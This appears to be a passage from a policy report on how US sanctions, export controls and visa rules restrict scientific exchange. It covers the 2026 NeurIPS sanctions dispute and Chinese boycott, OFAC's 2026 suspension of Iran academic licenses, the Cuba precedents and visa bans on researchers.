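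In 2025 the government also narrowed the exemption in another field, when the Justice Department issued rules under IEEPA to keep large sets of sensitive American data from China and other countries of concern. The rules exempt informational materials, as the statute requires, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials* limits that term to "expressive material" and excludes technical or functional data. This is hard to reconcile with the 1994 conference report, in which Congress said it meant to protect the flow of information of any type. If courts accept the Justice Department's definition, a scientist could send a colleague in China an article about a covered dataset but would need another legal basis for sending the data.

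## The NeurIPS sanctions dispute of 2026

In March 2026 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most prestigious meetings in AI, interpreted US sanctions law too broadly and turned researchers away. The California nonprofit foundation that runs the conference announced that it could not accept papers from organizations under US sanctions, and it pointed authors to the wrong set of lists. It apologized four days later, though the law had not changed in the meantime. Two judges had stopped President Trump from stretching the same law to cover TikTok in 2020, but courts are not usually involved when a conference stretches it.

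### From the handbook to the apology

On Monday, March 23, the foundation released its handbook for authors and reviewers. The handbook said US law barred NeurIPS from providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It linked to Sanctions List Search, a public tool on OFAC's website. Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters, reported that NeurIPS had until then refused papers only from organizations on the SDN list. A Huawei engineer who typed the company's name into the tool would have found it listed and concluded that NeurIPS would no longer accept their paper.

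The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on March 25 by urging all Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or provide it with any academic services. According to *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (Zhan, 2026), the society said it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences if the conference did not promptly correct its mistake. Chinese universities consult that catalogue in promotion decisions, so removal would have made a NeurIPS paper count for less in a young researcher's career for years.

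The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined the criticism on March 26, accusing the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Reviewers were already leaving. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) named two Tencent researchers who had declined senior roles and a University of Illinois professor who refused to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country, also refused, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The conference's first public reply, posted on X on March 26, was vague and contained no apology.

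On Friday, March 27, CAST announced that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and stop counting papers accepted there as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects. NeurIPS apologized soon afterwards. It explained that the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). It replaced the link and rewrote the policy.

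### What the search tool covers

OFAC's tool searches several lists at once, with very different effects. The SDN list bars nearly all dealings. Another list, which includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, names companies that the US government associates with China's military or surveillance industries. It bars Americans only from trading in those companies' securities. An American who buys a Huawei bond may therefore be breaking the law, but the ban doesn't apply to reviewing a Huawei paper.

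The tool does not search the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports. Huawei and SMIC are also on that list, as is Harbin Institute of Technology, a university the department added in 2020.

| List | What it restricts | Did the NeurIPS link search it? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Nearly all dealings | Yes | Skoltech in Moscow |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trading the companies' securities | Yes | Huawei, SMIC, Megvii |
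| Entity List (Commerce) | Exports without a license | No | Huawei, SMIC, Harbin Institute of Technology |
| Chinese military companies (Pentagon) | Pentagon contracts and research awards | No | Huawei, SMIC, Tencent |

Press accounts confused these lists. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's website said Huawei, SMIC and three other companies were on the SDN list. Yicai Global (2026) reported that NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the "entity list". *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026), a Wired article, likewise described the Entity List as part of the linked database and named Tencent as one of the companies affected.

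The confusion mattered because the Entity List includes many Chinese universities. A professor in Harbin who read that NeurIPS had barred everyone on the Entity List would have felt excluded, although the link did not cover Harbin and the Entity List does not forbid Americans from reviewing a paper. The misreading probably made the boycott more popular than the handbook alone would have.

### What the corrected policy still excludes

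Under its new policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses papers from anyone on the SDN list and from any person or institution that it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" a listed party. It accepts papers from organizations that are only on OFAC's other lists. The policy page, which was meant to correct a legal error, mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

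The SDN list covers more than the drug traffickers and militants it is often associated with. Tang put the number of Chinese entities on it at about 873. It also includes Skoltech, the Moscow university that MIT cut ties with in February 2022, so the policy as written excludes Skoltech's machine-learning researchers.

Some Russian scientists have kept publishing abroad by leaving their employer's name off the paper, but that would be difficult at NeurIPS. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires authors to keep an online profile of their recent affiliations, including consulting work that takes up at least a fifth of their time. The profile is meant to catch conflicts of interest, but it would also reveal a tie to a listed organization.

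NeurIPS believes it has no choice, because Americans may not provide services to SDNs and it counts reviewing and publishing as services. It describes its policy as consistent with those of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, the two big American computing societies.

However, the law is less clear than the policy suggests. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) points out that no court has decided whether peer review is a prohibited service. In 2004 OFAC accepted that IEEE's peer review fell under the informational-materials exemption as long as authors decided what to change. NeurIPS edits papers less than IEEE's journals did, since authors prepare their own pages in a fixed format and make their own revisions after review. There is therefore a good argument that an American conference may review and publish a paper from Skoltech.

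Other conference activities are harder to defend. A registration fee from a blocked university is a financial dealing, and OFAC has sometimes treated giving a speaker an audience as a service in itself. NeurIPS could perhaps publish such a paper without letting its authors register or speak, but it would be taking a legal risk for very few papers. It could also ask OFAC for a license. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have explained whether the organizers had "tried and failed" to get a waiver or had never tried.

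Other researchers wanted the foundation to leave the United States. Holding the 2026 conference in Sydney makes no difference, because US sanctions apply to an American foundation wherever it meets. Moving the foundation abroad would help somewhat, but its American organizers and reviewers would still have to comply with US sanctions as individuals.

### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

IEEE had caused a similar dispute seven years earlier. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers, though they could still submit their own. IEEE apparently feared that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei reviewer would count as an export. The CCF suspended cooperation with one of IEEE's largest societies. In early June, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to publishing, IEEE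 let Huawei's employees review again.

Since 2016, the export rules had not controlled manuscripts under review for open publication, so IEEE could have found most of the answer there. The department's clarification mostly reassured IEEE rather than giving it a new right.

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers the 2026 correction more fragile than the one in 2019, because it rests on the foundation's own reading of the law, which OFAC has not endorsed. That seems too pessimistic about Huawei's present position, since the securities list plainly has no bearing on papers. The danger is that OFAC moves Huawei to the SDN list. A listing normally takes effect at once, and the corrected policy would then require NeurIPS to refuse Huawei's papers without any new decision by the conference. The same would apply to Tsinghua University if it were listed. Tsinghua contributed more papers than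 any other institution to the 2025 conference, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

### Who pays for caution

The informational-materials exemption and the fundamental research exclusion both remained in force during those five days, but neither stopped NeurIPS from turning papers away, because neither obliges a publisher to review anything. A Huawei engineer therefore had no obvious legal claim against the foundation.

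The foundation also had a reason to be too careful, because it could face a large fine for accepting a forbidden paper, while refusing a lawful one would mostly hurt the authors. A conference that misreads the rules affects more people than a professor who does, because it can shut out whole companies rather than a co-author or two.

The boycott changed this calculation because caution now harmed the conference as well. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions that year and 21,921 technical reviewers, nearly all of them authors or their colleagues, working for free. A conference with fewer submissions can accept a larger share of them, but when reviewers leave, the remaining papers are reviewed less well.

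The number of those reviewers who were Chinese is not public, and estimates of China's share of the papers are hard to reconcile. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* credits institutions in mainland China with 12% to 15% of accepted papers, while the analysis in The Wire China put China ahead of the United States in 2025. The Economist estimated that about half of the 2025 papers had an author with a Chinese academic background. By any of these measures, NeurIPS could not easily do without Chinese researchers.

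It is impossible to know whether the boycott forced the correction. NeurIPS says it made the change because it discovered a mistake, and researchers outside China had also complained. But the timing and a comparison with Iran suggest that the boycott may have mattered. IEEE took over two years to restore normal editing for Iranian authors after 2001, but only days to readmit Huawei's reviewers in 2019. The Iranian case was legally harder, since OFAC at first ruled against editing, but Iranian engineers also had much less to withhold. If bargaining power decides how quickly a publisher corrects an overcautious rule, scientists from small or isolated countries will wait longest.

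The boycott was also a bigger threat to scientific contact than the rule that provoked it. The rule would have excluded a few dozen Chinese companies, including some important research groups. The CCF asked every computer scientist in China to stay away, including those at universities NeurIPS had never meant to exclude.

### The boycott after the apology

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) kept its measures in place after the correction and does not seem to have lifted them since. They are narrower than many reports implied. Under its *Statement* (2026), CAST withholds credit only in applications for its own projects, and it will still recognize a paper's influence if a Chinese national society evaluates it fairly. Both measures apply only to the 2026 conference, though CAST could renew them.

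The CCF had demanded equal submission rights for all institutions, and the corrected policy does not fully meet that demand. The society does not appear to have withdrawn its boycott call, but it also does not seem to have carried out its threat to delist the conference. In late May, the conference-tracking page *Conference Information* still showed NeurIPS with the society's top grade, though such sites can be slow to update.

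The measures deterred some researchers. In April a former area chair, one of the senior volunteers who oversee reviewing, told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because co-authors at other institutions had different priorities.

The number of Chinese researchers who stayed away is still unknown. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, 2026, with satellite meetings in Paris and Atlanta, and no breakdown of submissions by country seems to be public. There was clearly no complete break, since researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group are among the organizers. Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is an invited speaker in Sydney. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人*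 (2026), he is the first scholar at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

Submissions to another AI conference offer limited evidence of the CCF's influence. Chinese researchers sent more than 4,000 papers to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2026, over 60% of the total, even though the CCF had lowered the conference's grade from A to B. Xing (2026), in *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, concludes that people may overestimate the influence of the CCF's grades, and reports that visa refusals did more to keep Chinese authors away from the meeting in Germany. But a lower grade is a much milder signal than a call to refuse all contact, and some authors may have submitted before they heard about the downgrade.

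The dispute may have a slower effect by strengthening China's own AI conferences. In the weeks after the apology, CAST and other national bodies asked the organizers of these conferences how to make them more competitive, a scientist who helps run one told The Wire China. If the conferences do become more competitive, Chinese researchers will have less need to submit to NeurIPS, and a future boycott will do less harm to Chinese science.

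## US general licenses for academic exchange with Iran, suspended in August 2026

On August 24, 2026, almost six months after the United States went to war with Iran, OFAC suspended the two general licenses on which most of Iranian universities' formal dealings with American universities depended. The rule took effect the same day. Unlike the NeurIPS case, in which someone had misread a list, the suspension was deliberate. Iranian universities also had no equivalent to the papers and reviews that Chinese researchers could withhold from NeurIPS in response.

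### What the licenses allowed

The Iran sanctions forbid Americans from providing most services to people living in Iran, and admitting, teaching and examining students count as services. In March 2014 OFAC issued *General License G*, a standing permission for some of this work. It let accredited American universities sign student exchange agreements with Iranian universities, give scholarships to their students, process applications and tuition from people in Iran, and recruit teachers who worked there. Testing companies could hold university entrance examinations in Iran. Americans could also support nonprofit projects to reduce illiteracy or reform education.

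OFAC gave students broad permissions but was cautious about science. The license did not authorize exports of goods, software or technology. People in Iran could take online undergraduate courses in the humanities, social sciences, law and business, but only introductory ones in science, engineering and mathematics. A student in Isfahan could therefore take a first programming course from an American university but not an advanced course in machine learning.

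Research in Iran had similar limits. The license covered only people "actively enrolled" at an American institution, which excluded professors. Undergraduates could do noncommercial research in any field at an Iranian university, but graduate students could do it only in the humanities, social sciences, law or business. A doctoral student in chemistry who wanted to work in a Tehran university's laboratory needed a specific license from OFAC.

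The other academic permission, section 560.554 of the Iran regulations, covered conferences. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*, it let Iranians take part in public conferences, performances and exhibitions in the United States, and let Americans pay for or receive the related services. Iranians still needed a visa from the State Department to attend. The section also covered events in third countries but not in Iran, so an American who wanted to speak at a conference there needed a specific license.

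Engineers in Tehran and California could never rely on either general license to run an experiment together. The suspension ended teaching, testing and conference contact but had little effect on joint laboratory research.

### From the first strikes to the denial policy

Both licenses had stayed in force through several earlier crises. When President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, OFAC withdrew permissions to import Iranian carpets and food and to negotiate aircraft sales, but it kept General License G. That license also stayed in force during the twelve-day war of June 2025.

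The larger war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes on military, government and infrastructure sites. The US and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June and opened talks on ending the war, but they kept exchanging strikes (Brennan, *Iran live updates*, ABC News, 2026). As part of the June arrangement, OFAC allowed trade in Iranian oil for two months (Iran Watch, *Issuance of Iran-related General License*, 2026), but it revoked that permission after 16 days (Iran Watch, *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License*, 2026).

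| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel begin large-scale strikes on Iran |
| April 8 | A ceasefire begins |
| June 21 | OFAC issues a temporary license for Iranian oil, valid to August 21 |
| July 7 | OFAC revokes the oil license; heavier fighting resumes the next day |
| August 24 | OFAC suspends five general licenses, including both academic ones |
| September 8 | The wind-down period for the five licenses ends; OFAC suspends aviation permissions |
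| September 10 | OFAC begins to presume that it will deny specific licenses |

By late August the administration was shifting from bombing to economic pressure. Amiri (2026) reported in *Trump warns of 'economic D-Day' against Iran* (Associated Press, August 21) that American stockpiles of key weapons were shrinking and that Trump had promised an "unprecedented" level of economic warfare. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast. The Treasury sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and threatened foreign companies that worked in five more sectors of Iran's economy.

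It also suspended the five licenses. Besides the two academic permissions, these covered sports exchanges, programs American colleges ran for Iranian students in third countries, and personal remittances, such as money sent to a parent in Iran.

### Reasons and procedure

In *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026), OFAC said it suspended the licenses "to align with changes in the foreign policy of the United States" toward Iran. It cited Iran's "continued disruptions to global energy markets", attacks on American partners, rebuilding of weapons programs, "efforts to monetize the Strait of Hormuz" and support for terrorist groups. It did not claim that student exchanges, conference talks or English tests had contributed to any of these actions.

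The U.S. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, quoted Bessent's aim of severing "every economic lifeline that sustains this tyrannical regime". It said the suspended licenses had allowed some remittances and "Iranian access to the U.S. cultural and academic system". That access is hard to see as an economic lifeline, since tuition and test fees mostly flow from Iran to American institutions. *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, concluded that none of the suspended licenses gave the regime meaningful support.

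Military research at some Iranian universities would be a better argument for the suspension, but General License G never covered organizations sanctioned over weapons proliferation. The United States had already sanctioned Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which works under Iran's defense ministry, on those grounds. On the day of the suspension, the Treasury also sanctioned a network that it accused of buying sensitive equipment for the university. Another possible reason for the suspension is that the administration wanted ordinary educated Iranians, as well as the regime, to feel isolated. Debevoise reads it this way, as a sign that American pressure now targets academics and athletes too.

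The suspension required little procedure. A single sentence stayed "indefinitely" the three permissions that appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, including the conference license. General License G was not in the code, so OFAC could suspend it with a statement in the same document. OFAC's director alone signed the rule. OFAC skipped public notice and comment, again by invoking the exception for foreign affairs functions. It filed the rule at 4:15 p.m. on August 24, effective that day, and scheduled it for publication in the Federal Register two days later.

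OFAC's *General License BB* (2026) authorized, until 12:01 a.m. on September 8, transactions needed to wind down activities under the five licenses. This fifteen-day period was long enough to refund an examination fee but too short to complete a semester.

OFAC suspended the licenses rather than revoking them, so their text is intact and another short rule could reinstate them. Universities that then rebuilt exchange programs would be taking a risk, since OFAC could suspend the licenses again just as quickly.

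### Aircraft safety and the end of specific licenses

On September 8 OFAC sanctioned a number of Iranian airlines and suspended four more provisions. It announced this in *Iran-related Designations; Counter Terrorism Designations; Updates to Iran-related General Licenses* (2026) and listed the suspended provisions in an updated notice, *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). Three of the provisions were general licenses, for payments to cross Iranian airspace, for refueling and emergency repairs, and for flying certain civil aircraft to Iran temporarily. The fourth, headed "Aircraft safety", was a policy of considering individual applications for work to keep civil aircraft safe.

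OFAC's *General License DD* (2026) gave users of the first three until September 23 to wind down. It left out aircraft safety, probably because a policy of considering applications does not by itself authorize any activity that would need winding down.

The loss of the aircraft-safety provision weakens the case that a safety purpose will protect an exemption. Badly maintained airliners endanger passengers who have no say in Iran's foreign policy, and people on the ground in any country they fly over, but the provision lasted only fifteen days longer than the academic licenses. The administration had decided to ground Iran's airlines, which the Treasury accused of carrying fighters and weapons, and helping to maintain their aircraft conflicted with that goal.

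Specific licenses seemed at first to offer universities another route. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), issued on August 24, directed people to OFAC's website if they wanted a specific license for something the suspended licenses had covered. Seventeen days later, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced a presumption of denial for applications, effective immediately, except where the law required a license and in circumstances such as "risk to life, limb, or environmental safety".

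The University of California had told its staff in August that such applications take three to twelve months or longer. A university that applied on the day of the suspension was therefore unlikely to have an answer before the policy changed. OFAC's wording of the new policy seems to cover applications already pending.

The exception for legally required licenses probably protects exports of food and medicine, because an act passed in 2000 limits the president's power to stop them. No statute requires OFAC to license academic exchange. The safety exception seems designed for emergencies. OFAC took the same approach in October, when it blocked several ships and issued a license for "limited safety and environmental transactions" involving them, as listed in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 21, 2026* (2026). A leaking tanker would easily qualify, but research to prevent accidents that may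 happen years from now, including AI accidents, would be less likely to, because the applicant could not point to anyone in immediate danger.

On the day it announced the denial policy, OFAC also announced a $1,427,230 settlement with an individual who had given management advice to a leading Iranian software company. The case also involved dividends and real estate in Iran, so it has little to do with universities. But advice was the main service at issue, and a professor who reads the announcement may well hesitate to give any.

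### What remained legal

Neither of OFAC's suspension notices names the publishing license, so an American can still write up finished research with a colleague at the University of Tehran. The notices also do not suspend a rule that lets Iranian students with US visas do whatever their visas allow. OFAC could not have suspended the exemptions for informational materials and personal communication this way, because Congress set them by statute.

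The visa rule helps few people while the United States bars most Iranians from entering. In Cleary's reading, American universities also can no longer enroll students who live in Iran, or take payment from them, without a specific license or some other authorization. Even an applicant there who qualified for a visa would still need a university that could lawfully process the application.

OFAC could have suspended the publishing license by adding one number to its rule, and it has not explained why it didn't. Judging by the 2004 dispute, it may have been concerned that the publishers would bring the same lawsuit again and that it might lose. Universities have no comparable statute to rely on when they admit a student or hold an examination.

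The campaign against Iran was still under way in late November. The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* described an American military blockade of Iranian oil shipments, and OFAC added more names to the SDN list on November 23 (*Iran-related Designations*, 2026). OFAC does not appear to have restored any of the suspended licenses by early December.

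### Tests, admissions and joint papers

The suspension affected applicants to foreign universities first. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American nonprofit, runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE, which some graduate programs require. It canceled all its appointments in Iran by September 8. Duolingo also withdrew its English test.

Only Iranians who live abroad can still take ETS tests. Times Higher Education's *English language test ban in Iran 'unfair and counterproductive'* (2026) had earlier reported, citing an ETS spokesperson, that Iranian nationals could still take the tests abroad, but ETS's *Update on Testing in Iran* explains that the organization cannot accept registrations or payments from people who ordinarily live in Iran, even for a test in another country. Since September 9, ETS has also refused their new requests to send out scores from earlier tests, so a student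 in Tehran who took the TOEFL in the spring may be unable to send the result to another university.

The stricter position follows from the text of General License G, which authorized examinations for residents of Iran wherever they were. OFAC's suspension of the license therefore affected a resident of Tehran taking a test in Armenia as much as one taking it at home.

Duolingo seems to have gone further than the law requires. It blocked users with Iranian identity documents, although the sanctions on services to Iran depend mainly on where a person lives. An Iranian citizen who has lived in Toronto for years but has only an Iranian passport could lose access to the test. The company may have had no easy way to check where its users live.

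The American rule that halted these tests in Iran can also make it harder for Iranians to apply to universities in other countries. DW's *Iranian students in limbo as sanctions halt GRE, TOEFL tests* (2026) includes an interview with an Iranian who was preparing to apply to a university in Italy and had first planned to take IELTS, the main British alternative. When IELTS became unavailable in Iran, the applicant persuaded the university to accept the TOEFL instead, but then the TOEFL became unavailable too. The applicant would now have to travel abroad for a test, at considerable expense. A petition asking for the tests to return had more than 6,000 signatures by early September.

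The effects of the suspension are hard to separate from those of other disruptions to Iranian universities and students that year. Ziabari's *Iranian Academics and Students Pay the Cost of War* cites Iran's science ministry as reporting that 39 days of bombing damaged or destroyed more than 30 universities and 800 research laboratories. The government had already closed campuses for 56 days during protests, and it repeatedly cut off the internet. The organization that ran the IELTS English test in Iran had closed its operations there in January, before both the war and the suspension.

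American universities responded by reviewing more than the suspension required. The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) told staff that export control officers had to review all new or ongoing activities involving Iran, Iranian institutions or people in Iran. UC Riverside's *Urgent message about interactions with Iran* explicitly included publication and co-authorship, so a professor there must get a review before starting a paper with a colleague in Iran, even though the publishing license is still in force.

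The caution has some basis, since the publishing license probably doesn't cover the research behind a paper, and most scientists research and write at the same time. But for a professor with one Iranian co-author, a review means forms and delay, and dropping the paper is easier. Such decisions leave no record, so it will be hard to count the joint papers lost this way.

### Iran's bill on foreign academic contact

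Times Higher Education's *Iran poised to criminalise unapproved academic collaborations* (2026) reported on September 10 that Iran's parliament had approved a bill imposing its own restrictions on academic exchange. Academics could go to prison for up to 30 years for unapproved contact with foreign universities, and joint research and co-authorship without state approval would be crimes. The Ministry of Intelligence would decide which foreign institutions Iranians could deal with for scholarships, contracts and scientific events. The bill would also restrict some interviews with foreign media.

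The bill was not yet law. Parliament had sent some ambiguous articles back to committee, and the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, still had to approve the bill. Alireza Qaiumzadeh, an Iranian-born physicist in Norway, hoped that resistance from officials and academics would stop it. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran called on the government to withdraw it immediately.

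If the bill becomes law, it will apply to contact that American law still permits. An American who writes a paper with someone in Tehran under the publishing license breaks no sanctions rule, but the Iranian co-author could face prison unless the intelligence ministry has approved the work. OFAC can't remove that risk by restoring its licenses. Americans who dealt with Soviet scientists in the 1950s had the same problem.

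Negar Partow, a senior fellow at Indiana University, described Iranian students as "sandwiched" between the loss of the American license and their own government's laws. Iranian officials who distrust foreign universities could now also argue that the United States had itself ended academic exchange, which makes the bill harder to oppose. There is no evidence that the suspension caused the bill, which parliament had been considering before September.

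### Was academic exchange the first thing to go?

The academic licenses lasted 177 days after the first strikes, and OFAC revoked the oil license seven weeks before it suspended them. The oil revocation is weak evidence against the idea that governments cut science first, because the oil license was part of a new diplomatic arrangement that was collapsing, and revoking it restored the old embargo. The events of 2018 are better evidence, because OFAC then ended long-standing commercial permissions and kept the academic ones.

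When the administration chose economic escalation, it suspended academic exchange in the first round, partly because the United States had forbidden most trade with Iran for decades and had little left to stop except the few dealings with Iranians that were still lawful. Debevoise noted that the government had announced only limited new sanctions despite its sweeping language, and most of the new pressure consisted of threats against foreign companies. Suspending academic exchange gave the Treasury something to announce at almost no cost to American business, which fits the suspicion that governments cut scientific contact because it is an easy gesture.

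A president acting against a rival that still trades heavily with the United States could cut many other ties before academic exchange, but cutting most of them would cost American companies money. We cannot tell from the Iranian case which consideration would prevail.

Legal form explains more of the outcome. OFAC had discretion over everything it suspended on August 24 and September 8, and the exemptions that Congress wrote survived. But the publishing license and the visa rule also survived, even though OFAC had discretion over them too. Legal form showed what OFAC could easily end. The timing depended on a change in strategy rather than on the start of the bombing, which came almost half a year earlier.

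### The Cuban comparison

American academics have lost and regained licenses for Cuba several times without a war. In 2004 the Bush administration required most American study programs in Cuba to last at least ten weeks, which ended many of the short courses colleges offered there. A group of academics sued, arguing that the rule violated academic freedom, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2008. President Obama dropped the ten-week requirement in 2011 and moved more academic travel to general licenses in 2015.

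In September 2020, under President Trump, OFAC removed the general license for attending or organizing professional meetings in Cuba. It kept the general license for professional research there, so an American marine biologist could survey a Cuban reef but needed a specific license to discuss the results at a conference in Havana. In 2022, the Biden administration restored the general license for meetings.

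The Cuban licenses changed mostly with the party in the White House. Both cuts came in presidential election years, when Cuban American voters in Florida had unusual influence, and neither was a response to a military crisis. Academics regained what they had lost almost seven years after the 2004 cut and less than two years after the 2020 cut, in both cases only after a president from the other party took office. If the Iranian licenses follow the same pattern, they could stay suspended well after the fighting ends.

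## Visas, travel bans and exit controls

The exemptions in export and sanctions law protect information and transactions, but none gives a scientist the right to cross a border. For example, the fundamental research exclusion is little help to a Chinese doctoral student if a consular officer denies their visa.

A president can also stop entry easily. Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners after finding that it would be detrimental to American interests. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency, seek public comment or win a vote in Congress. President Trump signed an entry ban on 12 countries on June 4, 2025, and it took effect five days later.

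### The right to hear a foreign colleague

Americans have argued in court that refusing a visa to a foreign scholar violates their own right to hear that scholar. The leading case concerned Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist whom American academics had invited to several meetings. The 1952 act excluded advocates of communism unless the attorney general granted a waiver. The attorney general refused one, citing unscheduled activities on Mandel's previous visit.

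A lower court sided with the Americans who wanted to hear Mandel, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Under the ruling, courts must accept a refusal like Mandel's if the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason" for it. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, this test does not weigh the interests of the people who want to talk with the applicant. One dissent called the exclusion an "extraordinary governmental interference with the liberty of American citizens".

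*Trump v. Hawaii* extended this deference to bans covering whole countries in 2018. Hawaii had challenged Trump's first-term travel ban partly because its state university recruited students and faculty from the affected countries. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4, holding that section 212(f) "exudes deference to the President in every clause" and that the ban needed only a plausible connection to national security.

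A lawsuit can still embarrass the government into reversing a visa decision. In 2004 the government revoked the visa of Tariq Ramadan, a Swiss scholar of Islam, which prevented him from taking up a post at the University of Notre Dame. American academic groups sued, and in 2009 an appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton ended the exclusion in January 2010.

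The First Amendment protected Gabor Rona's work from sanctions, but it would give him little help if the government refused a visa to a foreign lawyer he had invited to speak to his students.

### From political exclusion to technology review

In the 1950s, American officials used the 1952 act against some of the world's best-known scientists. Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate in physics, planned to spend a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton starting in 1954. Officials refused him a visa, apparently because he had visited Soviet colleagues before the war. The government reconsidered after American physicists protested publicly, but by then Dirac had arranged to go to India.

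Congress removed most of the political grounds for excluding foreigners in 1990. Immigration law still lets a consular officer refuse people who seem to be coming to break export-control laws, which means the officer has to guess what an applicant will do. A review called Visas Mantis grew out of that rule in the late 1990s. An officer who sees a sensitive subject on an application, such as nuclear engineering or advanced computing, can send the case to Washington, where the State Department, the FBI and other agencies check it. A researcher coming to join a project that qualifies as fundamental research may still wait months for clearance.

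After the September 11 attacks, the number of reviews and the delays both grew. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 71 cases of science students and scholars from the spring of 2003 and found that the review took 67 days on average. By November 2004 the average had fallen to about 15 days, after the agencies added staff, gave consular officers clearer guidance and started to send cases electronically. In 2005 the State Department also made a student's clearance valid for up to four years, so students who travelled home no longer needed a new review each year.

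These improvements did not reach everyone. Hani Goodarzi, an Iranian biologist, came to Princeton as a graduate student in 2006. *The Quiet Loss of Iranian Scientific Talent in US Labs* (Goodarzi, 2026) describes months of processing that ended in a visa good for one entry within three months. Leaving the US would have meant applying again from abroad with no clear date of return, so visiting family was practically impossible.

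Visas Mantis is still the best example of a security check that the government made much less harmful without abandoning it. Officials judged applicants one at a time, and they could measure and shorten the wait.

### The 2020 proclamation on Chinese researchers

President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 on May 29, 2020. It denies F and J visas, the main ones for students and exchange scholars, to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to an organization that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing resources between civilian and military uses. The ties that count are having ever studied, worked or done research at such an organization, or currently receiving its funding, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Undergraduates are exempt, as are people in fields that officials consider irrelevant to military-civil fusion. The State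 Department's list of relevant fields includes AI, according to the immigration law firm Law and Border.

*Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that the proclamation leaves several key terms undefined, so the number of people it bars depends heavily on how officials interpret them. The government has not published a list of the Chinese institutions concerned, so an applicant from a large university may not find out that the university is covered until the visa is refused.

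*Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), a report in the state-owned China Daily, describes some of the results. A handwritten note on one refusal gave the applicant's attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology as the reason. Another student reportedly lost a visa for having gone to a high school affiliated with a listed university. China Daily has an interest in such stories, but Wendy Wolford, a vice-provost at Cornell, made a similar complaint. She wrote to the secretary of state about consulates' "unclear, localized interpretations" of the rule.

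The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, according to The Express Tribune's *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). The PIE News, an education news site, cites a count of 1,964 refusals under the proclamation in 2021. That is small compared with the tens of thousands of student visas that Chinese citizens received that year, but the refusals fell on the people most likely to do research. The count excludes anyone who did not apply because they expected to be refused.

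President Biden kept Proclamation 10043, which has no end date. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to go further and "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Fortune (2025) reported that he had halted the scheduling of new visa interviews for international students the day before. Trump softened the threat within weeks, during trade talks with Beijing, and in August 2025 said that the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, but he did not withdraw the proclamation. The episode suggests that Washington treats Chinese students partly as a bargaining chip, which makes their access less secure but also gives Washington a reason to preserve it.

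### The entry bans of 2025 and 2026

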